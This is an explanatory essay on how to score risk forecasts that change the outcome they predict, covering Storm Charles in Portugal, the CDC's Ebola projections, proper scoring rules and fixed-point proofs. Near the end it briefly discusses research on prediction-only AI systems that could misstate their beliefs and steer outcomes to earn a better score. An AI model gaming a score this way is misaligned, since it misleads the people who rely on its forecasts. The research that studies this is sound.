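# Scoring risk forecasts that help prevent the harm they predict

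## Why a heeded warning is hard to score

A risk forecast states how likely some harm is, such as a flood, an epidemic, or a computer system failure. The usual way to score one is to compare it with what happened. This works well for an eclipse, because nobody can change whether it happens. It works less well when people act on the forecast. A government that believes a flood warning may evacuate the valley, and a forecast of many deaths is then compared with a count of zero.

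In November 2026, as a major Atlantic storm, Charles, approached Portugal, the government closed all of the country's roughly 8,000 schools, shut non-essential public services and told people to stay at home. According to the Associated Press, in *Portugal closes all schools and non-essential services* (2026), this was the first time in living memory that schools had cancelled classes nationwide over a storm forecast. The storm did much less damage than the authorities had feared. Nobody died or was seriously injured, Euronews reported in *Governo preveniu, mas economia paga a fatura* (2026), while airlines cancelled at least 380 of the day's 921 flights. Complaints began the same evening. In *Confederação do Comércio culpa governo e televisões*, Ribeiro quoted Gustavo Paulo Duarte, head of the national trade and services confederation, who accused politicians of deciding out of fear and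 said that prevention could not mean stopping the country. In January the same government had drawn harsh criticism for preparing too little for another storm, Kristin.

Portugal's interior minister, Luís Neves, gave two defences of the warning about Storm Charles in a television interview, according to RTP's *Mau tempo. MAI nega "excesso de cautela"* (2026). He said that if people had not stayed at home, cars would have filled the roads and rescuers would not have reached some 1,600 incidents. He also said that Portugal might have faced a "colossal tragedy" if the storm had not divided into two cores. The storm did divide, for reasons unrelated to government policy, and Cabral, in *Tempestade Charles perdeu a força, mas Governo não se arrepende do alerta*, reported that it reached the mainland with far less force than the national weather agency's models had indicated. Closing schools does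 not weaken wind, so a scorer can still compare the wind forecast with the measured wind, and the public's response complicates scoring only for the forecast of harm to people.

The *response* is whatever people do to reduce a harm, whether or not a forecast prompted it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the response been different. Much of the argument about Charles depended on a counterfactual that nobody stated. Portugal's main business confederation said that the stoppage had cost more than the storm's damage, as RTP reported in *Paralisação do país devido à tempestade Charles teve impacto económico* (2026). Let C be the cost of the stoppage, D₁ the damage the storm did while people stayed indoors, and D₀ the damage it would have done on a normal working day. The confederation compared C with D₁, but the relevant comparison is between C and D₀ − D₁, the damage the stoppage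 prevented. D₁ could be small because the closure prevented a great deal or because there was little to prevent. Since the storm arrived weak, D₀ may well have been small too, and the confederation may be right, but its comparison does not establish that.

### Self-defeating forecasts and the preparedness paradox

A *self-defeating forecast* is a forecast whose publication makes the predicted event less likely. The English logician John Venn discussed the problem in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, a chapter of his nineteenth-century *Logic of Chance*. He observed that a published prediction about human conduct almost certainly has some effect on the people concerned, whereas the Nautical Almanac has no effect on the planets. His example was the prophet Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would fall, after which the people repented and the city survived. Even granting Jonah perfect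 foresight, Venn argued, the people might never have repented if he had foretold their repentance and escape. Venn allowed that a prophet could make a "hypothetical" statement covering either course, but a "categorical" one is "always in danger of causing its own falsification".

His distinction is still used, under other names. An *unconditional forecast* is a probability that already allows for whatever people will do. A *conditional forecast* is a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. A *no-action forecast* is a conditional forecast whose condition is that people do not take a named action. "Nineveh will fall" is unconditional in form. "Nineveh will fall unless its people repent" is a no-action forecast, so the city's survival after they repent does not contradict it.

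The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the subject its best-known terms in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In a footnote, he used "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that changes what people do and so fails to come true. The essay itself was about the opposite case, such as a false rumour that a bank is insolvent, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and so ruins the bank. Merton noticed that the person who spread such a rumour will afterwards cite the ruin as proof of having been right from the start. A critic of a self-defeating forecast can make the same bad argument, citing the absence of harm as proof that the forecaster was wrong from the start.

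People who accept that argument fall into the *preparedness paradox*, the mistake of concluding that a danger was small because preparation kept the damage small. The phrase had other meanings earlier. General Omar Bradley used it before a US congressional subcommittee in 1949 to describe the dilemma of budgeting for military preparedness, which a country cannot do without but which costs enough to bankrupt it. In 2017 the consultancy Roland Berger applied it to aerospace executives who felt well prepared for geopolitical changes they could do nothing about, but badly prepared for technological changes they could do something about. The present meaning spread with COVID-19. People can make the same mistake without a forecast. When a levee keeps a flood plain dry for decades, residents come to think of the land as safe, and developers build on it.

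### The Brier score, and what it takes for granted

A forecast of 70% is neither simply right nor simply wrong, so scoring it requires a rule. The most common one comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn W. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In its usual modern form, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a deadly flood a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the flood comes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

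Brier's own formula added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave exactly double these figures. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who knew only that frequency and said 30% each time would have scored 0.42. The comparison between the two scores matters more than either score alone, and it took ten forecasts to make. One dry day does not refute a 90% chance of rain, because it stays dry after one in ten well-judged 90% forecasts.

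Brier worried that forecasters would play the system, stating whatever would score well in place of what they believed. A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation: under such a rule a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. The psychologist J. Frank Yates described discouraging this kind of hedging as the purpose of proper rules. The Brier score is one of them, and the proof is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability q and states p. The expected score is

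q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p. The other is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so honesty is the best policy.

The proof treats q as fixed, whatever the forecaster says. This is the usual assumption that a forecast cannot affect the outcome, and a heeded warning violates it. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 90% chance of failing if nobody acts. The operator will lower the reservoir on any forecast of 80% or more, which cuts the chance of failure to 5%. If the engineer publishes 90%, the operator acts, and the expected score is (0.9 − 0.05)² + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.77, where lower is better. If the engineer publishes 75%, the operator does nothing, the chance stays at 90%, and the expected score is (0.75 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.11. An engineer who cared only about the score would understate the danger and leave the dam with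 a 90% chance of failing.

### Two errors

The engineer's 0.77 illustrates the first error a scorer can make, which is to mark down a sound warning because it worked. The opposite error is to excuse a false alarm by crediting the response with preventing the harm. In one joke, a man scatters powder to keep tigers away. When a neighbour points out that there are no tigers for thousands of miles, he replies that the powder must be working. Sceptics told this joke about Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Programmers repaired a great many of these computers in advance, and little broke.

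When a warning is followed by a response and then little harm, the forecaster's defenders and critics can both cite those facts. How far the facts favour either side depends on how effective the response was. Suppose a scorer initially considers two views of a danger equally likely. On the grave view, the harm has a 90% chance of happening without a response, and on the mild view it has a 5% chance. If the response removes 95% of the risk, the chance of avoiding the harm is 95.5% on the grave view and 99.75% on the mild one. A scorer who sees that the harm didn't happen should then lower the probability of the grave view from 50% to 49%. If the response removes only 10% of the risk, the chance of avoiding the harm is 19% on the grave view and 95.5% on the mild one, and the scorer should lower the probability of the grave view to 17%.

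The absence of harm is real evidence against the forecaster after an ineffective response, but almost no evidence after a highly effective one. The scorer cannot tell from the outcome how effective the response was. The tiger man wrongly inferred from the absence of tigers that his powder worked. He had no independent reason to think that powder deters tigers, or that there were any tigers nearby.

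### How people judge prevention

In practice, people seem more drawn to the first error. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), combined US election returns with records of natural disasters and of government spending on them. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending beforehand, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. This is good evidence that prevention earns few votes, but weaker evidence for the preparedness paradox, since voters who never noticed the spending would behave the same way as those who noticed it and thought it wasted.

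In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of a spacecraft project, using accounts that described the same decisions but ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck averted disaster. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure. In another exercise, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through threatening weather, and those who had learned of earlier near misses took the risk more often. Because luck rather than preparation saved the mission, these studies don't test the paradox directly, but they show that people infer the size of a danger from the outcome, as the paradox requires. Storm Charles, which split in two over the Atlantic, was partly a near miss of this kind.

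The pull can be resisted, and a recent disaster can reverse it. Cabral reported that ten months after Kristin, Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, answered the trade confederation by saying he could live with its complaint much more easily than with one from owners who couldn't open the next day because the government had done too little. But people forget the harm over time, and they forget it faster when prevention works. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh took the fact that people no longer talked about the ozone hole and acid rain as a sign that neither had ever been much to worry about.

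### What a scorer has to ask

Before calculating a score, a scorer has to establish whether the forecaster made an unconditional forecast, a conditional one, or a *scenario projection*, which is a model's estimate of what would happen if stated assumptions held. The scorer then has to determine whether the forecast changed what anyone did or whether the response would have happened anyway.

If a forecast was unconditional, a scorer needs to know whether the forecaster could have published any probability that would still have been correct after people reacted to it (a *fixed point*). If there was none, or if the forecaster didn't mean the claim unconditionally, the scorer needs to know how the forecast should have stated its condition and which response it should have named. When a forecast assumes no action and people do act, its condition fails, and no one can observe what would have happened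 without action. The scorer can sometimes use untreated cases or places that prepared less as a substitute, but sometimes has only a simulation of the world without the response. Forecasts of harm from AI raise all of these problems, and for some, such as forecasts of takeover or extinction, it is not obvious that any substitute exists.

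## Working out what was forecast and whether it changed anything

A scorer first establishes whether a forecast was unconditional, conditional on no action, or one scenario among several. The best evidence is what the forecaster wrote at the time, because critics and defenders both have reasons to reinterpret the claim later.

### Warnings, predictions and sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the researcher Stefan Schubert discusses why it is often unclear what a forecast claims. He distinguishes a prediction, which is what the forecaster would bet on, from a warning, which is what the forecaster thinks will happen unless people take appropriate action. In the terms used here, his prediction is an unconditional forecast and his warning is a no-action forecast. Schubert argues that people confuse the two, partly because predictions are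 more persuasive. Listeners can dismiss a warning about what will happen if nobody acts, because they know that somebody will, but they can't dismiss a prediction that disaster is likely for the same reason. A later essay, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, gives the example of climate scientists, who tend to sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. It suggests they fear that a forecast allowing for society's response would remove the worry that motivates that response.

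Schubert gave no evidence that predictions do move people more. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. Either way, the result is what he called *sleepwalk bias*, the habit of underestimating how much people will do to avoid a disaster. One of his examples was Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution.

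Readers replied with examples of disasters that people did sleepwalk into. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed, and the Titanic's crew failed to fill the lifeboats even though the ship took over two and a half hours to sink. Schubert answered that he claimed only that people sleepwalk less often than forecasters expect. Lists of examples can't settle a claim about frequency, and another reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of warnings, which is hard to assemble. Schubert later added that sleepwalking is more likely when the disaster arrives too fast, the people who could stop it can't clearly see it coming, voters have more immediate worries, or each country leaves the work to the others. A scorer who accepts these conditions can't discount every grim forecast by the same amount.

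The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 produced enough forecasts to compare. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 published studies and found 22 models that forecast case numbers assuming no response beyond what was already in place. Of these forecasts, 18 were too high. Forecasts that included some slowing of growth had errors about 90% smaller. Sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster, would produce this pattern. The same pattern would appear if modellers deliberately forecast what would happen without further action and people then acted.

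### The 1.4 million figure

The most famous Ebola forecast came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model of Liberia and Sierra Leone that moved people each day between four states: susceptible, incubating, infectious and recovered. Infectious patients were either in hospitals or Ebola treatment units, at home or in the community with precautions such as safe burial, or at home without effective isolation. Patients in the first two groups infected fewer than one other person each on average, while those in the third infected more than one. The modellers adjusted the size of each group and its infection rate until the model's case curve matched the cases reported up to late August, then ran the model forward.

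In 2014, CDC researchers estimated that if trends continued, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 8,000 reported Ebola cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. They suspected that many cases were going unreported, and to estimate how many, they compared the number of hospital beds their model implied were in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the real number, which was about 2.5 times as high. Multiplying 550,000 by 2.5 gives the 1.4 million cases reported in headlines.

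The correction was rough but not unreasonable. *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* used a different method and estimated that health workers had recorded about 30% of cases around Liberia's capital by mid-August, with a plausible range of 15% to 48%. A correction factor of 2.5 implies that they recorded 40%, which is within that range. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) says the agency had lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone by January 2015.

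The same report projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in some form of effective isolation by late December. Meltzer and colleagues also estimated the effect of delaying the expansion of treatment units. In their model, starting on 23 September led to a peak of 1,335 cases a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later led to 10,184 cases a day by 20 January, when the model's run ended.

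*US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions* (Tappero, Cassell and colleagues, 2017) gives the final count for the whole epidemic as 28,652 reported cases and 11,325 deaths, more than 99% of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The projection of 1.4 million cases is 49 times that case count, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the projection includes unreported cases and excludes Guinea. The USAID Office of Inspector General (2018) put the reported total for Liberia and Sierra Leone at 24,799. The projection without the correction for unreported cases was 550,000, or 22 times that total, so comparing like with like removes only about half of the discrepancy.

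### How the verdict depends on the reading

Meltzer and his colleagues wrote that governments had recently promised help, and that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as this help arrived. The projection failed badly if read as an unconditional forecast, but they did not offer it as one. They gave no probability for any of the totals, so a scorer cannot calculate a Brier score.

Their wording fits a no-action forecast much better. The January figure assumed no "additional interventions or changes in community behavior", and CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) described the estimates as "a warning and a call to action". Foreign aid increased and people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, so the condition was not met and the final count does not refute the forecast. Journalists and officials tended to read the condition as "if the world does not help",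 but it also required Liberians to go on behaving as before while their neighbours died, which was never likely. A forecast with such a broad condition is hard to refute, but it also gives a donor little idea of what would happen if only the foreign aid failed to arrive.

A scorer who treats the report as a scenario projection has to find the scenario whose assumptions came closest to events. Thomas Frieden, CDC's director at the time, and Inger Damon, who co-wrote the projection, tried to do this in *Ebola in West Africa* (2015). They reported that the model had projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January if urgent action followed, and that 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. The ranges match well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the scenario after seeing the outcome and changed its timing. Their comparison has interventions starting on 24 September, while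 the published scenario for Liberia had them starting on 24 August. Another scenario, which relied on expanding treatment units from 23 September, peaked at 1,335 cases a day, while Liberia's worst week had 509 cases. Using that scenario wouldn't have been a fair test either, since it assumed almost no isolation outside the units and Liberia achieved a good deal. When there are several scenarios, someone choosing among them after the outcome can usually find one that supports their view of the projection, whether favourable or unfavourable.

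In practice, people soon quoted the number without its condition. The Associated Press reported in *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy* that health officials stressed the highest figures when asking for money and staff, and the media put them in headlines. This resembles the slide that Schubert described, although here the modellers had written the condition down and others dropped it. Aaron King of the University of Michigan objected that people lose confidence in public health once officials "cry wolf". Meltzer told the Associated Press he was not sorry. When Ebola spread in Central Africa in 2026, CDC published scenarios ranging from 10,000 to more than 20,000 cases. Stobbe (2026) reported them in *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases*, this time with the condition "without strong public health measures" in the headline.

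### Did the forecast prompt the response?

A forecast isn't wrong just because its condition wasn't met, but the unmet condition doesn't show that the forecast did any good. To call the forecast self-defeating, a scorer has to check that it prompted the response, that the response happened in time, and that the response reduced the harm. If Liberians changed their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the CDC's forecast, the change may have saved thousands of lives without making the forecast self-defeating.

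Most of the evidence that the projection prompted a response comes from people close to it. Frieden and Damon called the model "key" to the speed and scale of the American and global effort. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues wrote in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that officials used it, along with other information, when they recommended a rapid increase in aid. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization, a former colleague of Meltzer's, told the Associated Press that the estimate had "galvanized countries". These people were well placed to know whether the projection made a difference, but most of them also had a stake in the answer. An epidemic that was doubling every few weeks would also have attracted money without the projection.

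Publication of CDC's projection did not prompt the largest American step, the military mission to West Africa. President Obama authorised the mission on 16 September, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Lessons from the Joint Force Command's Response to the Ebola Crisis*, and CDC released the projection on 23 September. CDC cautioned in its press release, which Infection Control Today carried, that the figures used August data and did not account for the relief effort already under way. CDC's modellers were using the model by early September, so a private briefing on the figures may have influenced the mission before CDC published them.

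The clearest case for the report's influence concerns its 70% isolation threshold rather than the 1.4 million figure. Frieden and Damon wrote that the threshold led to the creation of community isolation centres and led the US aid agency, USAID, to hire burial teams, first in Liberia and then in Sierra Leone.

### Did the response come in time?

New Ebola cases in Liberia peaked at 509 in the week of 14 to 20 September, according to CDC's November update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014). CDC published its projection three days after that week ended. Symptoms appear about six days after infection on average, so many of the patients in the peak week had caught the virus before Obama gave his order.

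Evidence other than reported case counts also suggests an early slowdown. Case counts alone can show a misleading peak, because overwhelmed clinics stop counting, and Liberia changed its data source in late October. Michigan Public (2014) reported that by 5 November, many Liberian Ebola hospitals that had overflowed in September had empty beds, and none of the treatment wards the American military had planned was open yet. The 11 units it built went on to treat 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine of the units treated none, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* (2015).

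Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, estimated that each Liberian patient infected 2.4 others in August, 1.7 around 6 September and 1.3 by 1 October. On these figures the epidemic was slowing before the larger international effort began, though it was still growing slightly at the start of October. The estimates deserve some caution, because Chowell and his colleagues used a logistic curve:

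C′ = rC(1 − C/K)

Here C is the number of cases so far, C′ is the rate at which new ones appear, r is the initial growth rate and K is the final size of the epidemic. As C approaches K, the last factor shrinks towards zero, so any fit of this curve predicts an eventual slowdown. The forecast was also too optimistic. Chowell and colleagues expected about 5,000 reported cases in Liberia in total, but the country had already reported 6,878 by 11 November.

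In Sierra Leone, by contrast, new cases peaked at 748 in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to CDC's December update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014). That was seven weeks after the forecast was published, so a response to it had time to make a difference.

### Did the response reduce the harm?

CDC made its own estimate of how many Ebola cases isolation prevented in Liberia. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, started from the September model, which had projected about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October if nothing changed. Liberia reported 6,525. They refitted the model to the later data and found that it matched if 20% of patients were in treatment units, 35% were in safer community settings and 45% had no effective isolation. They then reran it with no patients effectively isolated from 23 September onwards.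 This added 9,097 cases, which is their estimate of the number prevented. Removing only the treatment units added 2,244 cases, and removing only the community measures added 4,487.

This is reasonable evidence that isolation helped, but the calculation is partly circular. Washington and Meltzer inferred the share of patients in isolation from the curve that isolation was supposed to explain. They also credited the response with all isolation after 23 September, including the kind that existed before the expansion.

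Local people did much of this work. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led USAID's Ebola response, called the affected countries' ownership of the effort "the foundation of success" in *Struggling with Scale* (2019). In *Oversight of U.S. Government Ebola Responses and Emerging Global Health Threats* (2026), USAID's inspector general concluded that preparing for a worst case had left many beds unused and wasted time and money, and that contact tracing, infection prevention and safe burials had been more effective. Tolbert Nyenswa, who led Liberia's response, defended the empty treatment units, telling WGBH in *What Should Liberia Do With Its Empty Ebola Treatment Units* (2015) that the Americans had built what his government asked for. He may well have been right to ask, given what he knew when construction began.

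### How much was model error?

The response does not explain the whole gap. When Washington and Meltzer removed all isolation from 23 September, their refitted model gave about 15,300 cases by 31 October. CDC's September projection for the same date was 23,000, even though it assumed that existing isolation would continue. On CDC's figures, isolation after 23 September therefore cannot account for about 7,700 of the cases in the gap. Either people had already changed their behaviour by then or the original projection rose too steeply.

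The forecast for 30 September is a useful check because CDC published it only a week ahead, too late for readers to change the outcome much. Meltzer and colleagues expected 8,000 reported cases in the two countries. CDC's updates, both titled *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, gave 5,479 on 23 September and 8,371 on 19 October, and a straight line between them gives about 6,300 on 30 September. The forecast was therefore roughly a quarter too high before publishing it could have had much effect, although slow reporting may explain part of the difference.

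An error of that size grows quickly when the forecaster extends the curve. The modellers put Liberia's doubling time at 15 to 20 days. The 6,000 cases they expected there at the end of September would grow to about 290,000 by 20 January if they doubled every 20 days, and to over a million if they doubled every 15 days. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that it might be more appropriate to limit such projections to about three months, but their January figure lay almost five months beyond their last data.

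The same arithmetic limits how much credit the publication can be given. A response to it could have arrived before the peak only in Sierra Leone. The modellers expected about 2,000 cases there by the end of September, doubling every 30 to 40 days, which gives 14,000 to 27,000 by 20 January, or at most about 5% of the projected 550,000. The other projected cases were in Liberia, where new cases had stopped rising before CDC published the forecast.

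## Whether an unconditional forecast could have come true

The Ebola modellers attached no probability to their totals. Suppose a forecaster does publish an unconditional probability, such as a 60% chance that a river will flood a town, and the town responds by raising the banks. Before lowering the forecast's score, a scorer has to ask whether any probability the forecaster could have published would have been right.

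*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that no authoritative economic forecast could come true, because it would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price, farmers who believe the forecast plant something else, and the glut never comes.

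### The fixed-point argument

If an economist forecasts a very low wheat price, farmers will plant too little and the price will come out higher than forecast; if the forecast is very high, they will plant too much and the price will come out lower. Some price in between should, once published, lead farmers to plant just enough wheat to bring about that price. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a forecast exists if the price has an upper and a lower limit and the reaction to the forecast is continuous, with no jumps. Herbert Simon published a similar proof the same year for election forecasts, which may lead voters to join the predicted winner's side or rally to the predicted loser.

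Let r(p) be the chance of harm after a forecaster publishes the probability p. A fixed point is a value of p for which r(p) = p, and at least one exists if r is continuous. Because r(0) cannot be below 0 and r(1) cannot be above 1, the difference r(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right, which has to cross the diagonal.

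Suppose that r(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p in the flooded town. The chance of a flood is 60% if the forecaster publishes 0%, and each ten points added to the forecast prompts work on the banks that lowers the chance by five points. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30%, so the forecast is 30 points too high. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the chance is 0.6 − 0.2, or 40%, which matches the forecast.

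A forecaster who gives a probability can choose from more possible answers than Jonah, whose prophecy had to be all or nothing. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argued in a comment that a correct forecast usually exists for a quantity on a continuous scale but may not exist for a bare guess about who will win an election.

If a higher forecast always means less harm, r(p) falls as p rises, so there is at most one fixed point. Self-fulfilling forecasts can have several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper forecasting a bank run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct once published.

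### Finding the fixed point

The proof shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the townspeople react only half as strongly, r(p) becomes 0.6 − 0.25p and the fixed point moves from 40% to 48%. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is working out what would happen if the forecast stayed private. That seems too optimistic, since reactions to a forecast are hard to measure even afterwards. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on how prediction-market prices may influence elections, notes that researchers cannot yet separate the effect of the prices from that of polls and news coverage.

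A forecaster can get close to a forecast that matches the resulting flood rate by publishing each observed rate as the next forecast. If a forecast of 60% leads to a rate of 30%, and a forecast of 30% leads to 45%, the next forecasts are 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, closing in on 40%. The forecasts converge because each change in the forecast moves the risk by only half as much. Measuring each rate also requires many similar towns, and a forecaster warning of a single dam failure or a new epidemic has no such series to learn from.

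### Reactions that jump

Now suppose the town does nothing if the forecast is below 50% and evacuates, builds and pumps if it is 50% or more. The chance of serious harm is 60% if the town does nothing and 5% if it acts. Any forecast below 50% is too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no forecast is correct. The dam engineer described earlier was in the same position, because the operator acted only on a forecast of 80% or more.

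Critics of the 1954 proofs think such cases are common. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some of them, including Henshel, consider continuous reactions so unrealistic that the proofs hardly ever apply. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) showed that even an otherwise well-behaved model economy may have no statistically correct public forecast. Harel concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases.

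How common the problem is depends on who reacts. As the forecast risk rises, the total reaction grows almost smoothly if thousands of households each decide whether to leave at their own level of alarm, but it jumps if one government decides whether to close every school in the country.

Uncertainty about the threshold can restore a fixed point. Suppose the forecaster thinks the town's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%. As the forecast rises from 40% to 60%, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of harm falls from 60% to 5%, and the two match at about 45%. A scorer who later learns that the threshold was 50% will calculate that the chance of harm after that forecast was 60%. The forecaster still reported an honest belief, and the 15-point gap comes from not knowing the threshold.

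A forecaster who knows the threshold and deals with many such towns could instead publish a figure just under 50% for nine towns in every eleven and exactly 50% for the other two. Harm would strike 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, or half of all the towns, which matches the average forecast. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who mixes forecasts this way can always match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. But each town's forecast would still be about 10 points too low or 45 points too high.

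### What the Brier score rewards

Even when a correct forecast exists, another forecast may have a better expected Brier score. The expected score is still (p − r)² + r(1 − r), but r, the chance of harm after publication, now depends on the forecast p. The forecaster can therefore lower r(1 − r) by choosing a p that pushes r further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning about the world as it is.

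In the town where r(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the expected score works out as

0.6 − 1.7p + 2p²

which is lowest at p = 0.425.

| Published forecast | Chance of flood afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.600 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.239 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

The best-scoring forecast is 42.5%, nearly four points higher than the chance it produces. This distortion is small and happens to favour caution, but it runs the other way when the danger is more likely to begin with. If r(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the fixed point is 60% but the best-scoring forecast is 57.5%, so the forecaster scores better by understating the danger, which makes it slightly more likely.

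The threshold case is much worse. The best-scoring report is 50%, with an expected score of 0.25, although the chance of harm after it is only 5%. A report of 49.9% has an expected score of 0.2502, and the chance of harm after it is 60%. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore has almost no reason to prefer the report that lowers the town's risk by 55 percentage points.

### Whether a better scoring rule exists

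Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether some other proper scoring rule would do better. They had in mind AI systems built only to make predictions, but their proofs cover any forecaster who knows how people will react and wants the best score. For every rule that makes honesty the single best policy in the ordinary case, they found a reaction with only one fixed point and a different report that scores better than that fixed point. They also showed that if the reaction is picked at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

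For an event that either happens or doesn't, they found a remedy that works if the forecaster's influence has a known limit L, meaning that moving the forecast by one point never moves the chance of the event by more than L points. In the flooded town L is 0.5, but no such limit exists when a small change in the forecast can make the chance jump. Anyone who knows L can design a proper scoring rule under which the best-scoring report is as close as desired to the true chance. At every point on the scale, the rule must make the penalty for misstating the chance large compared with the gain from steering it.

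This guarantee requires penalties that grow exponentially along the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a rule that pays an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. They proved that every rule with this guarantee has much the same defect, so a flood agency probably wouldn't adopt one.

Even the impractical remedy fails when the forecaster must divide 100% between more than two outcomes, such as no flood, a minor flood and a severe one. For any given limit on the forecaster's influence, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error smaller than a certain margin. When the influence is small, that margin grows at least in proportion to it.

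To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters who maximised a version of the Brier score. With two outcomes and L at 0.5, the worst error was about 25 percentage points. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The distance exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs.

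These figures probably overstate the problem for warnings, because the two-outcome simulations covered only self-fulfilling reactions. If the chance of harm falls in a straight line as the forecast rises, the same algebra gives a maximum error of about seven points. A scorer should therefore worry less about steering when many people respond gradually than when one official acts only once the forecast crosses a threshold.

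A prediction market can also remove the motive for steering if each trader is too small to have much effect on the price. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that such a market settles close to a fixed point.

### Auditing the forecaster

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers checking forecasters directly. In its model, an event has some true chance before any forecast is made, and an honest expert reports that chance. The forecast may then move the chance towards itself, or an extreme forecast may move it towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. In either case, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards misreporting unless the original chance was 0%, 50% or 100%.

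Chan then added an audit, which the expert is more likely to fail the further the report is from the true chance. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the forecast moves it a quarter of the way towards the reported figure. Under the Brier score alone, the expert does best by reporting 80%. If the expected audit penalty is 4.5 times the squared gap between the report and the true chance, the best report falls to 71%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 70% but never exactly there.

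Paying the expert a flat fee and keeping the audit does remove it, because the expert can then influence only the audit penalty. But as Chan acknowledges, such an audit assumes that the auditor knows something about the true chance, and a false forecast may look just as plausible as an honest one. An auditor could probably catch an engineer who privately calculated 90% but reported 75%, but not one who had skewed the calculations too.

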